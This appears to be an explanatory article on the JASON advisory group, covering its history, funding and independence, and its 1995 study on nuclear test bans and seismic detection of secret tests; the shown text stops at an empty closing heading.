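# The JASON advisory group and independent scientists with access to defense secrets

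## What JASON is and how it works

JASON is a group of scientists, most of them university professors, who advise the United States government on technical questions, many of them secret. About 20 physicists founded it in 1960, and by May 2026 it had about 70 members from many scientific fields. Members hold security clearances and meet for several weeks each summer to work on studies that government agencies request and pay for. Current members choose new ones. The name is not an acronym, and members are called Jasons.

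The arrangement addresses an old problem, which is that anyone judging whether a secret weapon will work has to see the design, and only the people who run the program can grant access. Those same people usually pay for the advice, and some of them have careers that depend on the answer. An adviser who relies on the program for a living may therefore find it hard to be frank. The outside researchers who now test AI companies' systems face a version of the same problem, because the company that builds a model also decides who may examine it.

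Much about JASON is hard to check. *The Secret History of the JASONs* (2006), from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), notes that the group does not publicize its membership, that it meets behind closed doors, and that most of its reports are secret. The piece was prompted by a book by the science writer Ann Finkbeiner, who had interviewed 36 Jasons, roughly half the membership. For the early years, the best witnesses are the founders, whom the historian Finn Aaserud interviewed in the 1980s for the American Institute of Physics. By then their memories were more than 25 years old, and few papers survive to check them against. David Katcher, JASON's first executive secretary, told Aaserud (1986), in *Interview of David Katcher*, that the institute that first housed the group had thrown away its administrative files.

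### Origins

During the Second World War, American physicists built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project and developed radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere. Wolfgang Panofsky, a particle physicist who had been a Jason since 1965, thought those years had shown that physicists could get things done when the government supported them well and did not direct them (Panofsky 2006, in *The Jasons*). After the war, most of the physicists went back to their universities, and some still consulted for the military from time to time.

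The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957, and the U.S. government quickly reorganized its science. President Eisenhower gave scientists direct access to the White House through the President's Science Advisory Committee. The Pentagon created an advanced research agency, ARPA (now DARPA), and then an office to oversee all defense research, headed by the physicist Herbert York.

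In March 1958 three Princeton professors, the physicists John Wheeler and Eugene Wigner and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, wrote to the president's science adviser. They wanted a way for first-rate scientists to work on national security with few restrictions. This led that year to Project 137, in which 23 scientists heard about defense problems and proposed responses. One of them, the self-taught accelerator designer Nick Christofilos, came up with Project Bassoon, a plan to communicate with submerged submarines using extremely long radio waves.

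Wheeler and his colleagues hoped to go further and build a permanent national laboratory, where scientists would start new defense projects. But they found no director. Wheeler declined the post, and so did Marvin Goldberger, a younger theorist who had taken part in Project 137. Aaserud's history of the episode, *Sputnik and the "Princeton Three"* (1995), is subtitled "the national security laboratory that was not to be". Katcher doubted that the plan could have worked. He thought that hardly any of the best physicists would have left their research for two years, and that full-time defense work might have left them without new ideas.

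The younger physicists had their own plan, which was partly about money. According to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022), a magazine article rather than a historian's account, many academic physicists were more than doubling their salaries with summer consulting for the Pentagon. They got this work through defense contractors, who made twice as much from it as the physicists did. Goldberger, Kenneth Watson and Keith Brueckner therefore planned to sell their services directly, through a firm called Theoretical Physics Incorporated.

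A third effort began with Marvin Stern, a mathematician in the missile industry who had noticed the same older men on one defense committee after another, whatever the subject. In *Interview of Marvin Stern* (Aaserud, 1987), he said he had wanted to show defense problems to bright young academics who had never met one, give them no instructions, and see what they picked out. He also admitted to an ulterior motive, which was that some of them would get hooked. He took the idea to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that was sponsored by several universities and supplied the Pentagon with civilian analysts. Charles Townes, a physicist who would later win a Nobel Prize for his part in inventing the laser, had just become a vice president there. Stern and Townes flew to Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico where several of the younger men were consulting, and persuaded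 them to drop the firm and work under IDA.

Most accounts date that meeting to December 1959. The letters that Aaserud read aloud to Stern suggest an earlier date, because one of IDA's advisers was urging its president on August 13 to follow up on "the Los Alamos group". The participants also disagree about whose idea JASON was. Stern accepted that he had invented it, but not that he had carried it out, and said he had known nothing about the private firm until Aaserud mentioned it. Two or three schemes seem to have coincided when the Pentagon had money to spend, and the cheapest and most flexible one survived.

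According to Palladium, York, who knew many of the physicists personally, approved $250,000. The founders listed the people they most wanted to work with and invited them to Washington, where about four in five said yes. ARPA named the effort Project Sunrise. The members disliked the name, and Mildred Goldberger, the wife of the group's first chairman, proposed Jason, after the Greek hero who sought the Golden Fleece.

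Townes also recruited senior advisers. Palladium describes about three-quarters of them as well-known conservative hawks, whose presence would protect younger members with awkward political pasts. Katcher remembered Wheeler, Wigner, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller as senior advisers who could attend meetings when they liked. Membership lists often don't distinguish the advisers from ordinary members. The archival profile in SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, for instance, lists Wheeler, Wigner and Bethe as ordinary members.

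### From question to report

In the first years, nobody assigned the Jasons work. They met for a long weekend in the fall and another in the spring, spending two days in briefings by officials, officers and laboratory heads and a third discussing what they had heard. Briefers described problems in the hope that members would take them up, and members worked on whatever they thought they could do something about. Katcher believed they chose problems more for interest than for usefulness. Many of the topics came from Jasons or their friends who sat on the president's committee and knew where the technical uncertainties lay. The Jasons rarely reviewed other people's programs. During one such review, at a Navy laboratory, the oceanographer Walter Munk dismissed the opening presentation on the Navy's organization chart and put the hosts' schedule off by two hours.

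That freedom has narrowed. The Pentagon now hires a contractor to house JASON, and each study is a separate order under that contract, with its own price and its own sponsor, the agency that requests and pays for it. The sponsor chooses the subject, and the Jasons negotiate the form of the study. Ann Finkbeiner's *Nature* article *JASON past, present, and future* (2011) gives the fullest description of how they do this.

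JASON and its sponsors first negotiate the questions to be studied, in the months before the summer and especially around the spring meeting. A question has to be well defined, specific, answerable and useful. "Can an electric gun of this power fit on a tank?" would qualify, but "Should the army want electric guns?" would not. Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who was about to take over as head of JASON in 2011, planned to ask regular sponsors which kinds of expertise they needed most and to tell them what the group would not do. JASON had more requests that year than it could accept, so it could choose among them. Once the two sides agree, the contractor writes the formal proposal and the sponsor commits the money.

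Program staff then brief the Jasons who have signed up for the study on the secret material, and the Jasons keep asking questions into the summer. In Katcher's day, a member who found a gap in the information in July would ask Katcher to call Washington and have someone flown out.

The Jasons do their main work over about six weeks in La Jolla, California, in what Finkbeiner's sources described as grubby little offices. According to SNAC, the offices belong to General Atomics, a defense and energy contractor. The Jasons work from equations and first principles, and occasionally run an experiment. Katcher thought pairs did better than larger teams. Members of different studies hear about one another's work and criticize its weak points, so a draft has usually survived several hostile readings before any sponsor sees it. Finkbeiner found that both sponsors and members highly value these long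 arguments, which is why JASON dislikes members coming for only part of the summer.

Then the report goes to the sponsor, who owns it and may publish it, act on it quietly, or shelve it. The Jasons reviewed one electric weapon, the rail gun, which drives a projectile along two metal rails with an electric current. They concluded that it could shoot farther and faster than ordinary artillery, but that shrinking it to fit on a tank would take too many unlikely breakthroughs. The Pentagon's research office ended the army's program on their advice.

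Such a clear result is unusual, or at least seldom becomes public. Finkbeiner reported that JASON kept no formal record of what happened to its studies and that most of them disappeared into secret programs. The Jasons guessed that they had saved the government billions of dollars on technologies that would not have worked, but nobody can audit that figure. Katcher's estimate for the first seven years was more modest and perhaps more believable. He said that only a small part of the output was directly useful, but that this part repaid the cost of the whole many times over.

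Publication does not guarantee readers either. In the late 1970s, Jasons showed that trace gases added significantly to the warming of the atmosphere. They published the work openly, but according to Katcher, they wrote it so tersely that other researchers in the field took years to absorb it.

### Clearances and secret science

In the United States, a security clearance sets the highest level of secret information a person may see, up to top secret, and is granted only after a government investigation. Katcher remembered the process as long and a great nuisance, and worse for physicists, who tended to be involved in everything. JASON chooses its own members, but his account indicates that the government can in effect keep a candidate out. Before inviting someone, the leaders asked informally whether the clearance would be a problem, and if so, he supposed, they lost interest. He could not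 name anyone JASON had wanted and lost this way.

Even people with a clearance are given access to a secret program only if their work requires it. Stern told Aaserud that in the early 1960s, when Stern was a Pentagon official, Goldberger burst into his office, furious about a satellite experiment that was plainly worthless as science. Goldberger was right about the science, but the experiment was a cover for a more secret project to which he had no access, even though he was the chairman of JASON. Stern admired how quickly Goldberger had seen through the experiment, but an adviser can evidently reason correctly from what he has seen and still misjudge what a program is for.

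The argument for giving outsiders access to secret research is that it lacks science's usual checks on error. When researchers publish openly, reviewers examine the work before it appears and rivals examine it afterward, and any of them may find a flaw or fail to reproduce the result. Secret papers can't be sent to such strangers. The people competent to judge them may number a few dozen, and most of them work on the program, compete with it for money, or report to the person who runs it. The Jasons told Finkbeiner that science done in such small, closed communities risks losing touch with reality, and they saw advising on it as their niche.

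An agency's own advisory board may also be too polite to end a failing project. The JASON sponsors Finkbeiner interviewed would give her only a hypothetical example, in which an agency director has a technology that does not work and the board, reluctant to kill it, recommends more research. The director suspects the board of being kind and calls in JASON. One sponsor told her that handing the Jasons an unworkable technology was "like throwing raw meat to a lion". The same sponsors called the Jasons arrogant and naive.

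JASON is only a partial substitute for open review. Its reviewers in La Jolla are able and mostly have no stake in the program, but they are few, they know one another well, and they see what the sponsor shows them. The wider profession cannot test a secret JASON report or the program it reviews. In 2011, between half and three-quarters of the group's studies were secret.

### Who the members are

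A steering committee decides who joins. In the 1960s it had four or five members, took no formal vote that Katcher could recall, and admitted nobody if a colleague had a particular objection. People with distinguished careers pressed him about why they had not been invited. Membership had no fixed term, and IDA's staff put some effort into resisting officials who wanted one.

Those officials had a case, because a group that picks its own successors tends to pick people like itself, and JASON did. The first members were nearly all theoretical physicists, many of them friends, who had worked on the Manhattan Project or studied under people who had. Katcher thought the sameness helped because they could talk in shorthand, and he noticed some distance even between the theorists and the few experimenters. Stern, who had wanted a way to bring in newcomers, visited a summer session a few years after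 the founding and wondered where the new people were. JASON began to add scientists from other fields in the early 1970s, after some acrimony. Biologists followed in the 1990s, when the group had to run training sessions in which physicists learned to sequence DNA. By 2011 half of the Jasons were physicists. JASON had no women until it invited the physicist Claire Max in 1983, and in 2011 women were still only a tenth of the membership.

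JASON has high standards for membership, and its members tend to serve for a long time. According to a summary of a talk by Finkbeiner, 43 of the roughly one hundred Jasons up to the time of her book, *The Jasons*, had been elected to the National Academy of Sciences, and 11 had won Nobel Prizes. Joyce had served 14 years when he became head, which was still below the median length of service. Officials in charge of a weapons program come and go much faster, so a Jason may well remember an earlier version of a proposal and why it failed.

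Published figures for the group's size vary. It had about 20 members in 1960 and close to 40 later in that decade. Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) gives about 50, all of them tenured professors at major research universities. Finkbeiner's article gives 30 to 40 for 2011, and reports from 2019 give about 65. The most recent figure, about 70, comes from a Pentagon notice of May 2026, listed on the contracts website HigherGov as *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. Some of the variation is probably due to whether counts include senior advisers, a role Jasons may keep after they step back from regular work.

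### Pay and policy

Jasons earned $850 a day in 2004 and a reported $1,200 by 2019. A member who worked five days a week for the full six weeks would have earned $25,500 at the earlier rate and $36,000 at the later one. This is good money for a summer, but Finkbeiner noted that the same people could have made ten times as much consulting for industry. The work also takes up the part of the year when professors do much of their own research. Some members come to La Jolla for four days a week or skip a summer, and the Jasons refer to the problem of keeping people in attendance as the "sticking coefficient", a term from surface physics.

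The university salary matters more to members' independence than the fee does. A tenured professor who tells an agency that its gun will never fit on a tank may lose that agency's next study, but the professor's job, laboratory and pension are at the university. An engineer at the company building the gun doesn't have that security, nor does a consultant who lives from one government contract to the next. Katcher told Aaserud that the pay compensated members for their time and did not buy them.

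The financial security of a university job comes partly from government money, though. Palladium notes that more than 20 percent of Caltech's budget in 1964 came from the Pentagon, and that MIT received twelve times as much Pentagon money as Caltech. Professors at both schools therefore had reasons, however remote, to care about the Pentagon's goodwill.

JASON as a body is far more vulnerable than its members because all its money, from every sponsor, passes through a single host contract. IDA held the contract first, SRI International took over in the 1970s, and the nonprofit MITRE Corporation has held it since 1983. The host books travel, keeps the accounts, manages clearances and supplies rooms and computers suitable for secret work. The contract that MITRE won in February 2021, as the only bidder, had a ceiling of about $47 million, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010*, and the Pentagon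 later extended it to August 27, 2026. That ceiling averages roughly $8.5 million a year over those five and a half years, to cover the members' pay, the host's staff and everything else. Without a host contract, no agency can buy a study, and the Pentagon has cut off this funding route twice, in 2002 and 2019.

JASON also protects itself by not advising on policy. It could assess whether a rail gun can fit on a tank, but it would leave the army to decide whether to spend money on rail guns. This rule lets an official accept an unwelcome finding without also accepting its author's politics. In 2011, Joyce intended to remind sponsors of the rule and to tell them that JASON could do nothing useful in social science, which some had requested to help them understand insurgents and terrorists.

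Jasons do have political views. Panofsky believed that most of them favored arms control at heart, and that the military knew this and valued their objectivity anyway. Katcher said that politics never intruded on the work in his time, though he suspected that it influenced what people chose to work on. Such choices limit the group's neutrality even when its calculations are correct, because the answer to a well-chosen technical question can nearly settle a political one.

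### Boards whose members the Pentagon appoints

The Pentagon itself picks most of its other scientific advisers, often from the defense industry. The best-known group of these advisers was the Defense Science Board. On January 29, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it was merging the board with the younger Defense Innovation Board into a new Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, which reports to the undersecretary for research and engineering. The new board's remit is much broader than JASON's. One of its two subcommittees is to propose strategies that strengthen deterrence, and the other is to advise on management, personnel and commercial practice.

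There are sound reasons to have such boards. Executives from industry know what a factory can build and what it will cost, which a theorist may not, and a secretary of defense can fairly expect some say in who gives the advice. But an official who wants a certain answer can appoint people likely to give it. FAS's *JASON Abides*, from December 2020, argues that the main point in JASON's favor is that the Jasons insist on choosing their own members, so nobody can tilt a study through appointments.

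Other bodies share some of JASON's features, but none has all of them. The National Academy of Sciences also elects its own members, but it prefers work that is not secret, does no research itself, and can take years to produce a report. MITRE has many scientists with security clearances, but they work only for the government. Finkbeiner thought JASON most resembled small groups of academics such as the Information Science and Technology group, which advises DARPA, and Britain's Blackett Group, which advises the Ministry of Defence. Each group's sponsor created it and helps choose its members, who usually leave after a few years. Britain also tried for years to set up its own JASON, with help from the American group's leaders, but gave up because, according to Palladium, British physicists did not want to join.

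The merger of 2026 shows how much control the Pentagon has over a board it appoints. It can replace the members, rewrite the charter or merge the board into another one. Its only control over JASON's membership is through security clearances. If it dislikes JASON's advice, it can withhold secret material, keep the report to itself or stop paying.

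## Detecting secret nuclear tests and the 1995 advice on a test ban

JASON's longest line of work concerns treaties that ban nuclear tests, and Finkbeiner considers it the one area where outsiders can see the effect of the group's advice. A government considering such a treaty has two technical worries: other countries might keep testing in secret, and its own warheads might stop working if it can't set one off to check. The Jasons worked on the first problem in the early 1960s, along with many other groups. They took up the second in the 1990s, and in August 1995 President Clinton chose a total ban one week after their answer became public.

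### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Campaigners in the 1950s first demanded a test ban because of fallout from tests in the open air. Testing underground removed most of the fallout but made tests harder to detect. In September 1957 the United States fired Rainier, the first underground nuclear explosion to keep its radioactive products contained. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equal to the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT. From then on, anyone checking a ban had to rely mainly on the shaking of the ground.

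According to the seismologist Paul Richards and his co-author John Zavales (1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*), Western and Soviet scientists had seismic data from only one underground nuclear test, Rainier, when they met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out how to police a ban. The scientists looked almost entirely at the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave, which travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should move up first. An earthquake pushes some of the surrounding rock and pulls the rest, so at some stations the ground should move down first. In practice, the P-wave often grows so slowly out of the background noise that nobody can tell which way the ground moved first.

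The Geneva experts recommended a network of 160 to 170 stations on land, which they expected to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. New American tests that October made this estimate look too optimistic. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that there were almost no such earthquakes.

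They had found a better method, which compares P-waves, which pass through the Earth's interior, with surface waves, which spread along its surface. Earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions do. In 1963 seismologists compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. Most of the earthquakes had surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from any explosion with regional waves of the same size. An event with a strong P-wave and weak surface waves is therefore probably an explosion. Many events don't need this comparison because they happen deeper than anyone can drill or far out at sea.

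The method came too late for the 1963 treaty, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed them underground. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Richards and Zavales think the low opinion of seismology did much to prevent a complete ban, although it was not the only obstacle. Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet soil and Khrushchev offered two or three. Even if they had agreed, a complete ban probably lacked the votes in the Senate.

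### Muffling a test in a cavity

Early in 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, described a way to cheat on a test ban, which is called decoupling. An ordinary underground explosion melts and crushes the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb goes off inside a large enough cavity, most of its energy raises the pressure of the gas there. The walls then spring back without permanent damage, and the waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that decoupling could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300, but a government panel that reviewed the idea the same year thought a factor of ten more likely.

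Latter and the physicist Hans Bethe presented the theory to the Soviet delegation in Geneva. Bethe recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned", because it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. The Soviets asked why a country serious about a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

Decoupling was proposed before JASON existed. Finkbeiner reports that the early Jasons worked on whether seismic records could separate tests from earthquakes and whether an underground cave would muffle a test, but she names no particular result. Their sponsor, ARPA, ran Project Vela, the main American research program on detection. Kenneth Watson, one of JASON's founders, and Walter Munk sat on an ARPA advisory committee on detection, which Albert Latter's brother Richard chaired. JASON seems to have been one of several groups in which the same few people discussed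 the problem. R. LeLevier co-wrote the 1959 decoupling paper with Albert Latter, and a Robert LeLevier co-wrote JASON's 1995 study.

Decoupling has been measured well in only two nuclear explosions, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). In 1966 the United States fired Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton device, in a cavity that an earlier explosion had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The cavity weakened the seismic waves by a factor of about 72, the source of the "seventyfold" figure that both sides of the debate quote. In 1976 the Soviet Union fired 8 to 10 kilotons in a much bigger cavity, 74 meters across, at Azgir in Kazakhstan. That cavity was still too small for the yield and weakened the waves only 12- to 15-fold, and stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion. Computer models that matched the Sterling result had put the reduction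 at Azgir at 50- to 65-fold, so a government planning to cheat would be unwise to trust them.

A worked example shows what seventyfold muffling would mean. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give the usual relation for underground nuclear explosions in hard rock, which applies to the geologically stable regions that make up much of North America and Eurasia:

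magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

For 5 kilotons, the logarithm is about 0.70 and the magnitude is 4.97. A common shortcut treats the muffled explosion as an ordinary one with a seventieth of the yield, here about 71 tons, which gives 3.59. But the factor of 70 strictly applies to the size of the waves, not the yield. Because magnitude is a logarithm of wave size, the stricter method subtracts log10(70), or about 1.85, and gives 3.13. Khalturin and colleagues expect a fully decoupled test of around 5 kilotons to fall between 3 and 3.5, which fits the stricter figure better.

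The relation between an explosion's yield and its seismic magnitude varies from place to place, and in 1960 the Americans did not know by how much. They offered to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which they took to mean about 20 kilotons. That magnitude corresponded to about 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet test site and about 10 at the American site in Nevada. The Soviets accepted the threshold, and so nearly agreed to a much lower limit on their own tests than on American ones.

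An earlier clue came in March 1960, when the Soviets set off 660 tons of ordinary explosive underground and reported that it had shaken the ground as much as 5 kilotons would have under Rainier's conditions. Albert Latter did not accept this figure because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. Few details came out until the 1990s, and by then seismologists could see that the figure was about right.

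### What detection networks can see

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has an International Monitoring System with 321 planned stations. Of these, 170 are seismic, 80 sample the air for radioactive material, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, and 11 detect sound in the ocean. By February 2011, 264 had passed certification, up from three in October 2000. The organization in Vienna that runs the system reports what the stations detect but leaves each government to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The United States also has its own network, which the National Research Council considers better. Most of that network's capabilities are secret, however, so it is awkward to use as evidence against another country.

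In 2012 the National Academies, of which the Research Council is part, estimated that the international system had at least a 90 percent chance of detecting ordinary underground tests well below 1 kiloton anywhere in the world. In Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America, a country would have to keep even a fully decoupled test under 1 kiloton to limit its chance of being caught to one in ten. The 5-kiloton test in the example would therefore probably be detected in any of those regions. At Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, the system could detect an ordinary explosion as small as about 15 tons.

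Building the cavity would also be difficult. Fully decoupling a 5-kiloton explosion in salt requires a spherical cavity about 73 meters across and 900 meters underground. The cheapest way to make one is to dissolve the salt. This takes roughly 1.4 million cubic meters of fresh water, about seven times the cavity's volume, and the builder then has to hide the brine. North Korea has no known salt deposits. The National Research Council's seismologists thought a country anxious not to be caught would not try a test larger than about 500 tons in hard rock. They did not find it credible that any country of concern to the United States could hide a test of 1 to 10 kilotons this way.

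Sensitive instruments also pick up events that are easy to misread. On August 16, 1997, stations recorded a small event near Novaya Zemlya, and within two weeks American newspapers reported that officials suspected a Russian nuclear test. *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes 1997) identified it as an earthquake.

A careful government might still be able to hide a test with a yield of a few hundred tons or less. How much that matters depends on what anyone can learn from such a small explosion. The Jasons studied that question in 1995, but only for American warheads.

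### The question the Jasons were asked in 1995

By then the United States had gone three years without a test. President George H. W. Bush began a moratorium in 1992, and Clinton continued it. In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, extended it indefinitely. Many members expected the nuclear powers to stop testing in return.

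The nuclear powers meant different things by a "comprehensive" ban. The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER 2012) lists the exceptions they wanted. The United States wanted to allow explosions equivalent to up to four pounds of TNT, Russia a few tens of tons, and France several hundred tons. China wanted a limit of several hundred tons if there were to be any exceptions, because it feared that a lower limit would favor the superpowers. Some people in the American government and Congress also wanted tests of several hundred tons or more, according to Garwin (1995), in *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing*. Richard Garwin, who helped write the study, had done much of the design work for the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, in 1952.

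The Energy Department, which owns the weapons laboratories, paid for the study. It asked JASON how far tests at various yields would increase confidence in the safety and reliability of the existing warheads. It did not ask whether to sign a treaty, although everyone involved knew that the answer would bear on that decision.

Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had been a Jason since 1960, led the group of 14 authors. He brought in four veterans of the weapons laboratories as full members. Seymour Sack of Livermore and John Richter of Los Alamos had designed the first stages of thermonuclear weapons, and John Kammerdiener of Los Alamos had designed second stages. Robert Peurifoy, a retired vice president of Sandia, had been in charge of the non-nuclear parts of weapons, such as the arming and fuzing systems. Their presence made it harder to dismiss the study as the work of professors with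 no experience of building weapons, but because Drell had picked them, they did not speak for their laboratories.

### What they concluded at each yield

A modern warhead has two stages. In the first, called the primary, ordinary explosive squeezes a plutonium core, called the pit, until a fission chain reaction starts. The heat ignites a small amount of hydrogen gas inside the pit, and the neutrons from that fusion make much more of the plutonium split, a process called boosting. The boosted primary then sets off the second stage, which releases most of the energy. If the primary is too weak, the second stage may fail, so designers watch the margin between the lowest yield they expect from the primary and the lowest yield that will set off the second stage.

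Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, judged these margins adequate for every warhead type the United States planned to keep. They drew on records of more than 1,000 tests, including about 150 of modern types in the previous 20 years. They also reviewed the past problems that had needed a nuclear test to find or fix, and concluded that most came from incomplete design work that the laboratories had since corrected. They found that what new tests could add depended on the size of the explosion.

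The smallest were hydronuclear tests, which release less nuclear energy than four pounds of TNT. To keep the yield so low, experimenters have to change the primary drastically, for instance by using less explosive or a less reactive pit, so the tests provide little evidence of whether the real weapon works. They can show that a warhead will not produce a nuclear explosion if its ordinary explosive goes off by accident at a single point. The laboratories carried out about 55 of them for that purpose during an earlier moratorium, from 1958 to 1961, partly because computers could not yet handle the problem in three dimensions. By 1995 computers could, and the Jasons saw no need to repeat the tests. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had also sent a memorandum on the subject, *Hydronuclear Testing and the Comprehensive Test Ban* (1994), to the participants in that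 year's summer study.

Tests with yields of up to 100 tons would let scientists observe the fission that comes before boosting. The Jasons called such observations a partial and possibly misleading guide to how the weapon would perform.

The case for testing was stronger at about 500 tons, the yield at which the boost gas ignites and begins to burn. If the laboratories had to rebuild an aging primary with new parts or methods, and a reduced test of the rebuilt version went as expected, they could estimate with some confidence that it would also work at full power. The Jasons accepted this reasoning, but pointed out that these weapons would be rebuilt years or decades later. A few tests before a treaty took effect would improve the theory and the computer codes, but would not check those future weapons. To check them, the laboratories would have to keep testing indefinitely, which would make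 the treaty a limit on the size of tests rather than a ban.

Garwin also questioned whether a 500-ton test would be a good indicator of how a weapon would perform at full yield. A faulty weapon could pass if the early burn is less sensitive to small defects than the full yield is. If the early burn is more sensitive, a sound weapon could fail, and the laboratories might then redesign it and need a full-scale test of the new design. Only a series of explosions could show which was true. He pointed out that a 500-ton device weighing a few tens of kilograms would itself be a useful weapon, and that some Americans had been asking for one for a decade.

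The most informative tests were those above about 10 kilotons, which run the primary at full yield and ignite the second stage. If a warhead type developed a fault so serious that the country lost confidence in it, the laboratories might need a test of that size to confirm that the repair worked. The Jasons did not expect this to happen. If it did, the United States could leave the treaty under the standard clause that allows withdrawal when a country's supreme national interests are at stake.

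The Jasons concluded that a permanent test ban was consistent with keeping the warheads reliable, on several conditions. The government would have to pay steadily for a program to inspect warheads, study how they age and rebuild them, and would have to keep experienced scientists and working factories. Engineers would have to resist improving the weapons, because changes might make them less reliable. The United States would also have to continue to do without new designs. Even then, the Jasons warned, small changes might build up over the decades until confidence in the warheads fell. They favored experiments that combine explosives with plutonium or uranium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. *Subcritical Experiments*, a 1997 paper by Drell, Dyson and colleagues, reviewed the first two that the Energy Department planned.

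Most of this advice is strictly technical, and the Jasons left it to others to weigh the value of 500-ton tests against their political disadvantages. But they also advised the government to declare in advance that it was ready to leave the treaty if the warheads developed unexpected problems, which seems to be policy advice.

### From the summary to Clinton's decision

The authors agreed on a four-page summary by July 16, 1995, the 50th anniversary of the first nuclear explosion. Over the next few weeks Drell briefed senior civilian and military officials and the heads of the three weapons laboratories, and they received copies. The summary contained no secrets, but the Energy Department owned it and had not yet cleared it for release.

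On August 4 a senator who wanted $50 million for hydronuclear tests in Nevada read from the summary during a debate. Garwin, who thought the excerpt was out of context, reports that the department released the full text that same day by giving it to another senator, James Exon. The sponsor controlled publication but gave up that control because the senator had quoted the summary selectively. Otherwise the public might have waited much longer to read it.

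On August 11 Clinton announced that the United States would seek "a true zero yield comprehensive test ban". He also said he would be prepared to leave the treaty and test if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer vouch for a warhead type critical to the deterrent. This condition was close to the Jasons' last one, and it gave Defense Secretary William Perry and his successors a formal part in any return to testing. It is hard to say what Perry took from the study, because Garwin does not name the officials whom Drell briefed.

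Finkbeiner writes that the study allowed the Clinton administration to sign the treaty. Drell told the historian Mary Palevsky in 2004 that it "really made the case" that a ban was consistent with national security (Palevsky 2007, in *Interview with Sidney Drell*). Both probably overstate the study's influence a little. A test ban was already the government's stated goal, and the exception it sought was only for explosions of up to four pounds. Garwin and two former Los Alamos scientists had told President Carter in 1978 that the country could maintain its weapons without tests, and Raymond Kidder of Livermore had examined the question in a secret report in 1987. France, which was about to begin a last series of tests in the Pacific, endorsed a ban on all nuclear explosions the day before Clinton spoke.

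The study gave officials who wanted a total ban an answer to the argument for 500-ton tests, and its signers included people who had designed the weapons. It also removed most of the reason to insist on allowing four-pound tests. Clinton might have reached the same decision without the study, but he would have had a harder time defending that decision to the military and the Senate.

### Objections and replies

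Jacques Bouchard, who ran the military side of France's atomic energy commission, raised one technical objection in August 1995. He argued that modern warheads leave little room for change, and that because factories would use different machines in 15 or 20 years, copies of old warheads would differ slightly from the originals. Without tests, nobody could be sure the differences were harmless. Garwin replied that newer machines can be programmed to reproduce the old dimensions, including imperfections, and that the laboratories should avoid new materials inside the warhead. He added that no country had ever tested enough weapons to measure their reliability statistically, so all of them already depended on inspection and rebuilding. This is a good answer to the claim that tests used to guarantee reliability, but Garwin's reply is less complete on changes in manufacturing, which the Jasons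 themselves had listed as a long-term worry.

Opponents of nuclear weapons had a different complaint. In February 1995 the Los Alamos Study Group's *Stockpile Stewardship* attacked JASON's 1994 study, a review led by Drell of the Energy Department's plan for maintaining warheads without tests. The critics argued that JASON was not independent because many of its members, including Drell, had close ties to the department. The department funded Drell's own laboratory at Stanford, a center for particle physics. The critics also objected that the department had not asked the Jasons which of its projects were essential or whether the benefits justified the cost. The second objection is stronger, because good scientists can answer a narrow question honestly without examining the sponsor's budget. It also applies to the 1995 study, since the Jasons made a well-funded maintenance program a condition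 for giving up tests.

Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996, but the Senate rejected it on October 13, 1999, by 51 votes to 48. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), one reason was concern that other countries could hide small tests. Drell and Garwin both testified about maintaining the warheads, but the only witness who dealt specifically with verification was the deputy director of the CIA, who testified about it in a secret session. The Federation of American Scientists (2000) also blamed the treaty's supporters, most of whom had begun to campaign only a few days before the hearings, when many senators who seemed undecided had already made up their minds.

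Opponents whom Palevsky had met in Nevada told her that other countries could break the treaty while the United States never would. Drell answered that the United States could withdraw if its security required, and that it should work for better ways to check compliance. But the right to withdraw is of little use against cheating that nobody detects, so his answer depends on how good the monitoring is.

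In 2012 the National Academies found that the United States could maintain its warheads without testing them and could monitor other countries for tests. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber, 2012) records a Heritage Foundation event that April at which three defense experts questioned the Academies' report. One of them, John Foster, had urged the Senate to reject the 1963 treaty when he was director of Livermore.

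JASON has continued to review the maintenance program, including the aging of plutonium in the pits. Finkbeiner reports that one JASON study helped end the George W. Bush administration's plan for a new warhead, and that Congress has sometimes refused to renew a program's funding until JASON has reviewed the program.

### US testing policy in 2025 and 2026

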